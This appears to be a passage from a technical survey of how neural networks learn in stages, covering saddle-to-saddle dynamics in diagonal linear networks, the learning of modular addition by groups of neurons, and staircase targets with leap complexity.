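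Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow from vanishingly small weights follows the first round of this algorithm, provided that the best direction in step 2 is unique and the starting weights have some component along it. This follows from the early alignment described in the previous section. For later rounds, they proved that a random start has zero probability of converging to a saddle, so training moves on. To show that training leaves the saddle in the direction the algorithm would choose, they had to assume that the weights arrive there with some component along that direction. Jacot and colleagues later encountered the same gap.

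The first-round result was enough to refute a 2017 conjecture by Gunasekar and colleagues that gradient flow from tiny weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Li and colleagues constructed a 4 by 4 matrix completion problem with six known entries, each equal to 1 or 100. One solution has rank two and nuclear norm 400, and another has rank one and nuclear norm 20,002. Gradient flow reaches the rank-one solution, so in this problem it favours low rank over a small nuclear norm.

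In their experiments, the target was a 20 by 20 matrix of rank three with 30 per cent of its entries visible. Over 20 random starts at each scale, the path of gradient descent moved closer to the algorithm's path as the starting weights shrank. Networks with three or more layers passed much closer to the saddles than two-layer networks did, though going beyond three layers brought little further benefit. The depth equation explains why the deeper networks pass closer than two-layer ones. Suppose u starts at 10⁻⁶ for two modes of strengths 1.1 and 1. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached 0.24 with two layers, but only about 0.001 with three. Li and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind for the first round, again with each layer starting as a multiple of the identity matrix.

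### How much of the sequence has a proof

The earliest proofs of the full sequence avoid the problem of arrival directions by choosing convenient starting weights. In *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) studied two-layer networks whose starting weights already line up with the modes of the data. They showed that as the starting weights shrink, learning approaches the sharp steps of the previous section, with a mode of strength σ switching on at a time proportional to 1/σ. They also proved a version for ordinary gradient descent when the learning rate is small compared with the gaps between neighbouring singular values.

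Gidel and colleagues also relaxed the assumption of whitened inputs, allowing the input directions of the modes to have different variances as long as they are uncorrelated. A mode with input variance λ then settles at σ/λ, but σ alone still determines when it switches on. A mode with σ = 2 and λ = 4, which ends at 0.5, therefore appears before a mode with σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, which ends at 2. They also measured how far three image datasets violate each assumption, on a scale from 0 to 1. The violation of their assumption was about 0.03 for two standard sets of small images and 0.17 for the larger ImageNet, while the violation of whitening was about 0.7 for all three. However, the proof holds only if the violation shrinks to zero much faster than the starting weights, so strictly it covers none of these datasets.

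In 2023, Jin, Li and colleagues went beyond the first round in *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent*. They studied matrix sensing, the task of recovering a low-rank matrix from weighted sums of its entries, and showed that gradient descent from a small initialization learns solutions of increasing rank, one after another, until it recovers the target. Their result requires nearly isotropic measurements, which respond about equally strongly to low-rank matrices in every direction. Matrix completion fails this condition because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is hidden produces no response. The result therefore does not cover the experiments on 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 matrices.

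Two more recent proofs use exact solutions instead. Min and Vidal extended their time windows for each rank to initializations that are not aligned with the target. Their proof covers the symmetric problem with every entry observed and at least as many hidden units as inputs. Martin and colleagues started from the random initialization described in the previous section, used a closed-form solution to find the network's map between steps, and checked that each of these resting points is a saddle. This determines the direction of arrival without any extra assumption, but the closed form exists only for two layers and whitened inputs.

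No comparable proof has appeared for deeper networks with full weight matrices and a random start. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) lists the two settings with rigorous proofs as diagonal linear networks (in which each input coordinate has its own chain of weights) and two-layer networks under assumptions about the data. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) states that establishing the pattern over all of training, especially in deeper networks, "remains an open problem".

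## Diagonal linear networks, where the whole sequence of jumps is proved

Jacot and colleagues could not prove what a deep linear network does after its first step, partly because they could not establish the direction from which the weights reach the next saddle. A diagonal linear network avoids this problem by giving each input its own weights, which never mix with those of other inputs. For the two-layer version, mathematicians have proved, for almost any dataset, which saddles training visits and when it jumps from one to the next.

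### The model

The network predicts one number from several inputs by adding them up with coefficients, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, as in ordinary linear regression. The difference is that each coefficient is a product of two trainable weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Let L be half the mean squared error and gᵢ its slope with respect to βᵢ. Gradient flow on the weights is then

duᵢ/dt = −gᵢvᵢ

dvᵢ/dt = −gᵢuᵢ

If the inputs are uncorrelated, each coefficient behaves like a separate copy of the two-weight network from the first section. Correlations couple the copies by making the slope for one coefficient depend on the values of the others.

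Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, start every uᵢ at √2·α and every vᵢ at zero. All coefficients therefore start at exactly zero, and α sets the initialization scale. Adding and subtracting the two equations shows that uᵢ + vᵢ changes at the rate −gᵢ times itself, and uᵢ − vᵢ at the rate gᵢ times itself. If Gᵢ is the total of −gᵢ accumulated since the start of training, the solution is

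βᵢ = (α²/2)(e^(2Gᵢ) − e^(−2Gᵢ)).

The data affect each coefficient only through that coefficient's total. With α = 0.001, a total of 3.45 gives a coefficient of 0.0005, a total of 6.9 gives 0.5, and a total of 7.25 gives 1. A coefficient is therefore negligible until its total gets close to ln(1/α), which is 6.9 here, or to −ln(1/α) for a negative coefficient.

### Why small starting weights favour sparse solutions

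When there are more inputs than training examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. We can see which one training finds from the scaled totals sᵢ = Gᵢ / ln(1/α). In the limit α → 0, sᵢ must be 1 for a positive coefficient and −1 for a negative one, and can be anything from −1 to 1 for a coefficient of zero.

The gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the vector of totals is a weighted sum of them too. All perfect solutions give the same output on every training input, and therefore the same value of s₁β₁ + s₂β₂ + …. For the solution that training finds, this value equals the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For any other perfect solution, it is at most that solution's own ℓ₁ norm, because no sᵢ exceeds 1 in absolute value. Training therefore finds the perfect solution with the smallest ℓ₁ norm, which tends to be sparse, meaning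 many of its coefficients are zero.

Suppose the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and target 2, so that every perfect solution satisfies β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. Starting from vanishingly small weights, training finds (0, 1). Starting from very large weights, it approaches (0.4, 0.8), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Woodworth and colleagues worked out how the solution changes for initial weights between these extremes.

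### From the final solution to the whole path

Earlier complete descriptions of incremental learning covered only problems that split into independent pieces. *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Berthier, 2022) gave the first proof for coefficients that influence one another. It uses the variant βᵢ = uᵢ²/4, in which coefficients cannot be negative. The resulting equations are the ones ecologists use for populations of interacting species, with every population starting near zero.

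Berthier proved that, when time is measured in units of the logarithm of one over the initialization scale, the path converges to a process that jumps from one saddle to the next and stays still between jumps. At each saddle, some coefficients are active and minimise the loss with the rest held at zero. His proof requires every input to be positively correlated with the target, and no two inputs to be positively correlated with each other. Under these conditions coefficients only grow, so an active one never returns to zero. The conditions also imply that there are at least as many examples as inputs, which excludes problems with many perfect solutions.

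Pesme and Flammarion removed these restrictions and allowed coefficients of either sign. In their limit, measured in the rescaled time t/ln(1/α), the following algorithm gives every saddle and every jump time:

1. Start with all coefficients βᵢ and all totals sᵢ at zero.
2. Compute the slopes gᵢ at the current coefficients. Each total now changes at the constant rate −gᵢ.
3. Wait until the total of some inactive coefficient reaches 1 or −1.
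4. Jump to the coefficients that minimise the loss under three constraints: a coefficient with total 1 cannot be negative, one with total −1 cannot be positive, and all others must be zero.
5. Stop if all the slopes are zero. Otherwise return to step 2.

An active coefficient has zero slope at each saddle, so its total stays at 1 or −1. The loss falls at every jump, and the algorithm ends at the solution with the smallest ℓ₁ norm. After submitting their paper, Pesme and Flammarion learned that compressed sensing researchers had already proposed the same algorithm for reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements.

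### Two uncorrelated inputs

With two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and the target 2x₁ − x₂, the slopes start at −2 and 1, so s₁ rises at rate 2 and s₂ falls at rate 1. At rescaled time 0.5, s₁ reaches 1 and s₂ is −0.5. The coefficients jump from (0, 0) to (2, 0), and the loss drops from 2.5 to 0.5. The jump does not affect the second slope, so s₂ keeps falling and reaches −1 at time 1. The coefficients then jump to (2, −1), and the loss drops to zero.

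Each coefficient switches on at a time equal to one over its size, as the modes of a two-layer linear network do. Pesme and Flammarion proved that roughly the same happens if every small group of inputs is nearly uncorrelated and the target's coefficients differ enough in size. There is then one jump for each nonzero coefficient in the target, and none of these coefficients later switches off.

### A coefficient that switches off again

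Strong correlations can produce a different sequence. The next example is a scaled version of one that Pesme and Flammarion work through. The target is −x₁ + 10x₂, the mean squares of the inputs are 1 and 0.1, and the mean of their product is 0.2. The first input should have a negative coefficient, but because it is correlated with the second input, it is positively correlated with the target. The algorithm gives these stages:

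| Rescaled time | Coefficients | Loss | Totals at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (0, 0) | 3.5 | (1, 0.8) |
| 1 to 1.33 | (1, 0) | 3.0 | (1, 1) |
| 1.33 to 4.67 | (0, 8) | 0.3 | (−1, 1) |
| after 4.67 | (−1, 10) | 0 | unchanged |

At first the totals rise at rates 1 and 0.8, so the first coefficient activates first. It has the wrong sign because it compensates for the second input, which is not yet in use. The total for the second input then rises at rate 0.6 and reaches 1 at time 1.33. The best fit using both inputs is (−1, 10), but the first total is still at 1, so the first coefficient cannot be negative. The best fit under this constraint sets it to zero, and the coefficients jump to (0, 8).

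With the second input in use, the first total falls at rate 0.6. The first coefficient can become negative only after this total has fallen from 1 to −1, which takes 3.33 units of rescaled time. During this wait, the weights u₁ and v₁ shrink back to their starting values and then grow again with the opposite relative sign. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this effect sign-locking in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*.

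The second jump therefore removes one component and adds another. It accounts for most of the fall in the loss, but the number of active coefficients is one both before and after it, so counting nonzero coefficients would not reveal the jump. The most useful components also don't have to activate first. In a simulation by Berthier with four inputs, the last coefficient to activate reduced the loss the most.

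Pesme and Flammarion also show runs with more complicated jumps. In some, two coefficients activate at once, and in others, several switch off together. Their general upper limit on the number of jumps grows exponentially with the number of inputs when there are at least as many examples as inputs.

Gradient flow in this example also differs from the greedy algorithms of the previous section. A method that activates the coefficient with the steepest slope and then refits all active coefficients freely would go from (1, 0) straight to (−1, 10), skipping the saddle at (0, 8). Pesme and Flammarion point out that leaving each saddle in the steepest direction would amount to this method, which does not always end at the solution with the smallest ℓ₁ norm. Gradient flow differs because the totals carry over from one saddle to the next, so a coefficient with a moderate slope and a large total can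 activate before one with a steeper slope and a small total.

### Progress during a plateau

The totals measure progress that the loss does not show. With α = 10⁻¹⁰, the second coefficient in the example is about 0.00005 when the first one activates, which is far too small to affect the loss, but its total has already covered 80 per cent of the distance to activation. We can calculate the total from saved weights as Gᵢ = ½ ln[(uᵢ + vᵢ)/(uᵢ − vᵢ)]. The weights saved at a single point on a plateau, together with the current slopes, are enough to forecast which coefficient will change next, and when. This forecast relies on a formula that holds only for this architecture.

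A running average of the coefficients would hide the jumps. For the target 2x₁ − x₂, the average of the first coefficient from the start of training up to rescaled time t is zero until t = 0.5, then rises smoothly as 2 − 1/t. The lasso, a standard regression method that adds a penalty proportional to the ℓ₁ norm to the loss, gives the same coefficient when the penalty's strength is 1/t.

Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, proved that the match is exact in the limit whenever the lasso coefficients, multiplied by t, move in only one direction as t increases. Of 1,000 random problems with three examples and four inputs, 76 per cent met this condition. He proved an approximate match for the rest. In the two of these that he plotted, the averaged coefficients gave a lasso objective within 4 per cent of its minimum.

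### Conditions and finite starting weights

Pesme and Flammarion's theorem applies to gradient flow on squared error as α goes to zero. Its only assumption about the data is that the inputs are in general position, which rules out exact coincidences such as one input being a copy of another. Data drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability 1, but data made of yes-or-no answers may not. The theorem guarantees that the path converges uniformly to the predicted one over any bounded stretch of rescaled time that stays away from the jumps. The convergence cannot be uniform across a jump, because the true path is continuous and its limit is not. Pesme and Flammarion separately proved that the route between saddles also converges.

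The theorem does not say how small α must be. In their simulations, α ranged from 10⁻¹⁰ down to 10⁻¹²⁰, and the agreement worsened after each saddle. Berthier's plots, which use starting coefficients of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰, show a closer match for the smaller one.

Such extreme values are useful because the gaps between jumps grow only like ln(1/α), as in the two-layer networks of the earlier sections. Making a gap ten times longer requires raising α to the tenth power, for example from 10⁻³ to 10⁻³⁰.

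Correlations between inputs can also make a gap short to begin with. In the example with the wrong sign, the plateau at loss 3.0 should last 2.3 units when α = 0.001, barely longer than the first coefficient would take to rise on its own, so the plateau has little time to form.

In *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025) used a partly heuristic method from statistical physics to study finite starting weights in large random regression problems. In their simulations with 200 inputs and small α, the drops in training error lined up once they divided time by ln(1/α). They also found that when there are more inputs than examples, smaller starting weights give better predictions for sparse targets but slow training, both at the first saddle and right up to the end.

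Real training also takes steps of finite size. Zhao and colleagues ran gradient descent on a generalised diagonal network with four inputs, a learning rate of 0.1 and starting weights of about 10⁻⁶⁰. The coefficients settled close to the predicted values at each stage. However, one coefficient changed sign without first shrinking to its starting scale. Under gradient flow, it would have had to shrink first.

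Zhao and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for diagonal networks with three or more layers. In this version, each coefficient has its own thresholds in place of 1 and −1, set by the relative sizes of its starting weights. The network then minimises a weighted ℓ₁ norm, so the random starting weights can influence which inputs the final solution uses.

Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, start training from the coefficients of an earlier task instead of from zero. An inherited coefficient's total starts at 1 or −1. If the coefficient has the wrong sign for the new task, its total must move by 2 to reach the correct threshold, whereas the total of a coefficient missing from the earlier task must move by only 1. Their guarantees for the path again hold in a limit, here as the difference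 between uᵢ² and vᵢ² vanishes.

### What the proof depends on

The proof works because the loss is convex in the coefficients, though not in the weights, and each coefficient is a fixed function of its own accumulated slope. Mathematicians call this a mirror flow. The accumulated slopes already contain the direction from which the weights arrive at a saddle, so there is no need to track it separately. The possible saddles are also easy to list, since each one minimises the loss over the coefficients of some subset of the inputs, with all other coefficients at zero.

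Most of this structure disappears when the weights form full matrices. A matrix's modes can rotate during training, so a growing component has no fixed direction along which to accumulate a total. *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (2026) extends the jump description to a broad class of mirror flows, including one in which a matrix gains rank step by step. That flow differs from training a product of two matrices, which the paper calls "notoriously difficult" to describe precisely.

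Less has been proved for nonlinear networks. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) proves that nonlinear models learn in stages if their trainable weights are diagonal, but the proof needs additional assumptions about the training path. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) proved that their more general algorithm gives the same sequence as Pesme and Flammarion's in diagonal linear networks, but they have no such proof for two-layer networks in general. For the architectures that Zhang and colleagues study, the argument that training moves from saddle to saddle is partly heuristic.

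A diagonal network also has fixed features, which are the inputs themselves. Training only determines which inputs the network uses, and with what sign and magnitude. In an ordinary network, the hidden units must first learn useful directions, which can keep changing after the units become active.

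## Modular addition, where groups of neurons switch on in turn

Kunin and colleagues use an algorithm called Alternating Gradient Flows to predict the stages of training in two-layer networks where each neuron must learn the direction of its weights. The algorithm tracks both the direction and the size of those weights. Their main nonlinear example is a small network that learns modular addition.

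### The task and the network

Addition modulo 20 is addition on a circle of 20 positions, so 15 + 8 gives 3. Kunin and colleagues represent a number by rotating a fixed circular pattern of 20 values by that many places. The network receives the pattern rotated by a and the pattern rotated by b, and has to output the pattern rotated by a + b.

Any such pattern is a sum of waves. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles around the circle, and its Fourier coefficient measures the wave's size. The pattern in the experiment consisted of three waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5. Their coefficients were 10, 5 and 2.5, which correspond to wave heights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

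The network had 18 hidden neurons. If x_a and x_b are the two rotated patterns, each neuron computes

(u·x_a + v·x_b)² w

where u and v are its input weights and w is its list of 20 output weights. Kunin and colleagues trained the network on all 400 pairs of numbers, starting from small random weights.

### Dormant and active neurons

A neuron is dormant while its weights are so small that it has almost no effect on the output, and active once they are large enough to affect it noticeably. If the active neurons have reached a minimum of the loss with all the dormant neurons set to zero, the slope of the loss is zero for the whole network. Eighteen neurons can be divided into dormant and active ones in 262,144 ways, so training might pause in many places. The algorithm predicts which of these places training visits, and when.

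The neurons affect one another only through the remaining error, which is the target minus the network's current output. Near a saddle, the dormant neurons contribute almost nothing to that output, so each evolves as if the others did not exist. Kunin and colleagues define a dormant neuron's utility as the average, over all inputs, of the dot product between its output and the remaining error. Gradient flow on the loss pushes each dormant neuron toward higher utility.

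Let n be the overall size of a neuron's weights, and let U be the utility it would have if it kept its direction but had size 1. The neuron's output contains two factors of input weights and one of output weights, so its actual utility is Un³. Its size then follows

dn/dt = 3Un²

while its direction turns at a rate proportional to n. When n is 0.001, the direction changes at a rate of the order of 0.001 and the size at a rate of the order of 0.000001. The result is silent alignment, as in linear networks.

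The growth equation also gives the activation time. Kunin and colleagues count a neuron as active when its size n reaches 1. If n starts at n₀, this happens when the neuron's accumulated utility, the integral of 3U over time, reaches 1/n₀ − 1. Activation in a diagonal network also occurs when an accumulated total reaches a threshold, but that threshold grows only logarithmically with 1/n₀.

The full algorithm alternates between two kinds of step:

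1. Start with every neuron dormant.
2. Let each dormant neuron turn toward higher utility, and keep a running total of its accumulated utility. Stop when the first neuron reaches its threshold, and make that neuron active.
3. Run gradient flow on the active neurons alone until they come to rest.
4. Compute the new remaining error and return to step 2, keeping the current sizes and directions of the dormant neurons. Stop if there are no dormant neurons left or the loss is at a local minimum.

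The loss plateaus during step 2 and drops during step 3. An active neuron can also shrink until it is dormant again during step 3, as the coefficient with the wrong sign did in the previous section.

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* proves part of this description in a more general setting. It considers saddles at which some neurons in a deep network have zero weights. If training starts close enough to one of these saddles, those neurons' weights stay small for a long time while their directions converge.

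### How a small head start becomes a large lead

If two neurons have the same direction, a suitable choice of time unit turns both growth equations into dv/dt = v². Dividing by v² shows that 1/v falls at a constant rate of 1, so

v(t) = 1 / (1/v₀ − t).

Suppose two neurons start at 0.011 and 0.01. The larger one reaches size 1 at time 89.9, when the smaller one is still at 0.099, so a 10 per cent lead has grown to tenfold. If both start ten times smaller, the lead is 92-fold when the larger neuron reaches size 1. Under exponential growth, dv/dt = v, the lead would have stayed at 10 per cent.

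One neuron can therefore grow to full size while almost identical neurons remain small. In a two-layer linear network, weights that start small grow exponentially, so a large lead has to come from differences in strength between the modes.

### Three frequencies, three drops

Kunin and colleagues showed that a neuron's utility is highest when u, v and w are all waves of the pattern's strongest frequency, with matching phases. This maximum utility is proportional to the cube of the Fourier coefficient, so halving the coefficient divides the utility by eight. The table gives values for the experiment, computed from their formulas. The times are for a neuron that already points in the best direction for its frequency and grows from size 0.01 to size 1.

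| Frequency | Coefficient | Highest utility | Time to activate | Loss once learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.04 | 11 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 87 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.048 | 694 | 0 |

The loss starts at 6.56. Each frequency contributes its squared coefficient divided by 20, which gives 5, 1.25 and 0.31. In the experiment, gradient descent learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and its path stayed close to that of the algorithm run numerically from the same starting weights. The 18 neurons ended up in groups, each with its own frequency.

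After the first drop, the network outputs a single wave that peaks at position a + b. It can already add, but the output is only slightly higher at the correct position (1) than next to it (0.95). The second stage adds the wave of frequency 3, which changes these values to 1.5 and 1.24. The third adds the wave of frequency 5, which changes them to 1.75 and 1.24. This last wave could not identify the sum on its own, because it repeats every four positions. Each stage adds a new computation to the output, though it is the same kind of computation at a different frequency.

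### Why each frequency takes several neurons

A single neuron does this task poorly. It squares the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, which produces a constant and terms that depend on 2a, 2b, a − b and a + b. Only part of the a + b term helps. One neuron can therefore remove at most a ninth of its frequency's share of the loss. For frequency 1, it can remove at most about 0.56 of a share of 5.

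Kunin and colleagues proved that six neurons are enough to remove the whole share. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, give a construction that makes the number easy to understand. Let p and q be the signals a neuron receives from the two inputs. Two neurons with opposite output weights, one of which reverses the sign of q, together compute

(p + q)² − (p − q)² = 4pq.

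This removes the squares and leaves the product. Multiplying pq by the output wave at position c gives four waves that depend on c − a − b, c + a + b, c + a − b and c − a + b. Only the first peaks at the right answer. Three such pairs of neurons cancel the other three waves if their input waves are shifted by 0, 60 and 120 degrees and their output waves by twice as much. With six neurons for each of three frequencies, the total is 18, the same as in the experiment.

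The squares come from the architecture. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes a network that multiplies the two signals directly, so it has no squares to cancel. For this network, learning modular addition amounts to factorising a three-way table of numbers.

### What is proved and what is approximate

There are proofs of the formula for the utility, its maximum value, and the lowest loss that a group of neurons sharing one frequency can reach. Extending these results to a full account of training relies on several approximations, and one published claim needs correcting.

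A neuron entirely on a weaker frequency is at a local maximum of the utility, although Kunin and colleagues state that the utility has no local maxima other than the best one. Their claim would mean that almost every dormant neuron turns to the strongest frequency. If a neuron has matching phases and its weights are split between frequencies 1 and 3 in proportions A and B, with A² + B² = 1, its utility is proportional to 8A³ + B³. This expression is 1 when A = 0, falls to 0.993 when A = 0.1, and rises above 1 only when A is nearly 0.2. Such a neuron turns to frequency 1 unless its frequency-3 part starts out more than eight times as large. The predicted order can still hold, because a neuron on frequency 3 grows only an eighth as fast as one of the same size on frequency 1. The corresponding theorem by Marchetti and colleagues covers only the highest utility, not other local maxima.

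The predicted activation times assume that neurons turn to their best direction instantly. In two-layer linear networks, this assumption becomes accurate as the starting weights shrink. In modular addition, making the starting weights ten times smaller makes both the turning and the growth ten times slower, so turning always takes up the same fraction of the time before activation. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge this and present their times as lower bounds. Marchetti and colleagues avoid the problem by using a modified gradient flow in which each neuron's learning rate depends on its size, which makes small neurons learn faster.

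Another assumption is that all the neurons in a group activate at the same moment. But the algorithm activates them one at a time, and in the race described above, a neuron with a slight head start activates well before the others on the same frequency. Smaller starting weights make the gap longer, so if they are small enough, each large drop should break up into several smaller ones. The levels in the table would still show up as long as the whole group activates before the next frequency does.

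It is also uncertain whether neurons stay on their frequency while the loss falls. Kunin and colleagues present a proof that they do, but Marchetti and colleagues treat this as an assumption, because in general it is exact only if the unwanted terms have already cancelled. Until they cancel, the frequency-2 wave produced by squaring a frequency-1 wave can combine with the original wave and push a neuron toward frequency 3. Marchetti and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's weight lay in its dominant component and found that neurons did stay approximately on one component, more closely when the starting weights were smaller.

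The proof that the algorithm matches gradient flow in diagonal linear networks does not apply to this network, because the proof relies on exact formulas for every quantity in step 2.

### One-hot inputs

Most research on modular addition uses one-hot inputs, which represent a number as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the corresponding position. All the nonzero frequencies of a one-hot input are equally strong, so the highest utility is the same for each of them, and the theory no longer predicts the order in which the network learns them.

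He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied this case in a network of 512 ReLU neurons trained on addition modulo 23. After training, every neuron had a single frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies appeared in the network. To explain this, they analysed neurons that square their input and start from small weights. At first, every neuron contains a random mixture of all 11 frequencies, which grow in parallel without affecting one another. A frequency grows faster if it is already large and if its input and output phases match. Each neuron's random starting weights therefore determine which frequency comes to dominate it.

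Experiments by He and colleagues also suggest that the squared activation is a reasonable stand-in for ReLU. When they replaced ReLU in a trained network with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. With the identity function or the cube, it fell to about 4 per cent, chance level. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) similarly reports that networks trained with a squared activation learn to add pairs that were not in the training data.

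He, Wang and colleagues later proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) that each neuron settles on a single frequency with probability 1, and that these frequencies are spread evenly across neurons. The proof uses an approximation to the loss that is accurate while the outputs are small. It also holds the length of each weight vector fixed while the directions change, and lets the neurons grow only in a separate second stage. It therefore explains which frequency each neuron settles on, but does not show whether the loss falls in steps under ordinary training. A wide network has neurons on every frequency from early on, so there is no obvious reason for one frequency to appear in the output long before another.

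Modular addition is also the standard example of grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but learns to answer new ones only much later. The experiments above trained on every possible pair, which left no new ones to test. In a separate run, He and colleagues trained on 75 per cent of the pairs and added weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights. The network fitted its training pairs while several frequencies were still growing inside each neuron. The error on new pairs fell sharply later, because the dominant frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay removed the others.

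### Other groups and longer sequences

Marchetti and colleagues extended the analysis from addition on a circle to any finite group, meaning a finite set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. In some groups, the order of operations matters. Each group has building blocks called irreducible representations, which take the place of frequencies. Some of them are matrices instead of single waves, and the theory predicts that, other things being equal, a network learns the smaller ones first. The theory can therefore predict a learning order even for one-hot inputs when the building blocks differ in size. The effect of size is slight when the network combines two operations and grows with the length of the sequence.

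Longer sequences also require more neurons, because there are more unwanted terms to cancel. With the construction above, a two-layer network needs six neurons per frequency to add two numbers, 16 to add three and 40 to add four. In 2,205 training runs, Marchetti and colleagues found that networks somewhat too narrow for an exact solution often reached a good partial one, and in many of these cases training was unstable. A recurrent network, which processes the sequence one element at a time, can avoid this growth in width. The recurrent networks the team trained acquired the building blocks one after another, but no theory yet predicts when each one appears.

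## Staircase functions, where one learned feature makes the next learnable

In modular addition, the order of the stages depends on the strength of each frequency, and a network could learn any one frequency without the others. For other targets, learning one part depends on having learned another, because the gradient contains almost no information about some inputs until the network responds to others. The clearest examples are sums of products of ±1 inputs.

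### A staircase and a lone product

Suppose a network receives d independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target function depends on only three of them. Two possible targets are the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and the product x₁x₂x₃ alone. Such a product is also called a parity, because its sign depends only on whether the number of −1s is even or odd.

Consider a hidden neuron that computes σ(w·x), where σ is smooth. Each weight wᵢ starts near 1/√d, and the output weight is small and fixed. The network's output starts close to zero, so the error is almost exactly the target f. In suitable units of time, gradient flow changes each wᵢ at a rate equal to the average of f(x)xᵢσ′(w·x). Suppose σ′(z) = c₁ + c₂z + c₃z²/2 + …, where none of the constants is zero.

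Most terms in this average vanish, because a product of inputs averages to zero unless each input appears in it an even number of times. For the lone product, what remains is

dw₁/dt ≈ c₃w₂w₃

and the matching equations for w₂ and w₃. For the staircase, the largest terms are

dw₁/dt ≈ c₁

dw₂/dt ≈ c₂w₁

dw₃/dt ≈ c₃w₁(w₂ + w₃).

With 10,000 inputs, each weight starts at about 0.01. Up to constants, the staircase's three rates start at 1, 0.01 and 0.0002. Once w₁ reaches about 1, w₂ also grows at a rate of about 1, and then w₃ does too. For the lone product, all three rates start at 0.0001, and none of the weights can grow quickly until the others have grown.

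### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this difference into a general measure called leap complexity, or leap. When the products in the target are put in some order, each one adds a certain number of inputs that earlier products did not use. Each ordering has a largest such number, and the target's leap is the smallest of these largest numbers across all orderings.

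| Target | New inputs added by each product | Leap | Predicted training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | about d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1, 2 | 2 | about d |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | about d² |

The last column follows from their conjecture about online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which every step uses a fresh example. They conjecture that a fully connected network needs about d^(Leap − 1) steps to learn the target, or about d if the leap is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. The conjecture assumes that the number of connections is polynomial in d, that the starting weights have no preferred direction, and that the target depends on a fixed number of inputs as d grows.

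The conjecture also excludes a negligible set of exceptional targets. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ has leap 1, but x₁ and x₂ play identical roles, so their weights grow together and the network at first responds only to their sum.

Lazy training cannot take advantage of a staircase because its features stay fixed. Abbe and colleagues show that any method with fixed features needs at least about d³ examples to learn each of the three targets in the table, because each target contains a product of three inputs.

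### How a leap becomes a plateau

Once a network has learned the x₁ term of the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, w₁ is no longer small. w₂ then grows at a rate proportional to w₃, and w₃ at a rate proportional to w₂. These are the equations of the two-weight network near its saddle, so the wait is proportional to ln d. Larger leaps follow the escape law for deeper linear networks, with the leap replacing the number of layers and 1/√d as the initialization scale. The wait for a leap of k ≥ 3 is therefore about d^((k−2)/2), or √d when k = 3.

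Online SGD takes longer because each example gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. Over T steps with learning rate η, the noise moves each weight by about η√T. This movement must stay below the weights' starting size, 1/√d, or it would hide the differences between relevant and irrelevant inputs. The total training time ηT must also be at least d^((k−2)/2) for the relevant weights to grow. Both conditions hold only if T is at least about d^(k−1).

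With a leap of one, no small factor slows learning, so a pure staircase is learned in order but without plateaus. Abbe and colleagues trained a two-layer network on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with 50 inputs, and the network picked out all three relevant inputs in under 5,000 steps without pausing near a saddle. A leap of two increases the learning time only by a logarithmic factor. Clearly separated stages therefore require a large leap and many irrelevant inputs, as well as dependence between features.

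### Proofs and simulations

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), showed that a leap of one is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a very wide two-layer network to learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d.

Their 2023 theorem covers larger leaps, but only for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, which follow a bell curve instead of being ±1. Here the leap also counts powers. The target x₁² − 1 has leap two and x₁³ − 3x₁ has leap three, although each depends on a single input. The theorem applies to nested products, where each product contains the previous one and adds a leap of at least two.

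The proof changes the training method in two ways. First, it trains the first layer before the second. This leaves the error unfitted while the first layer learns, and the relevant weights would keep growing, so the proof also resets weights that exceed a limit and rescales the others after every step. The theorem gives the total number of steps, but with a fixed learning rate it does not show that smaller leaps take fewer steps. Abbe and colleagues show this by changing the learning rate between stages, provided that each leap is larger than the last.

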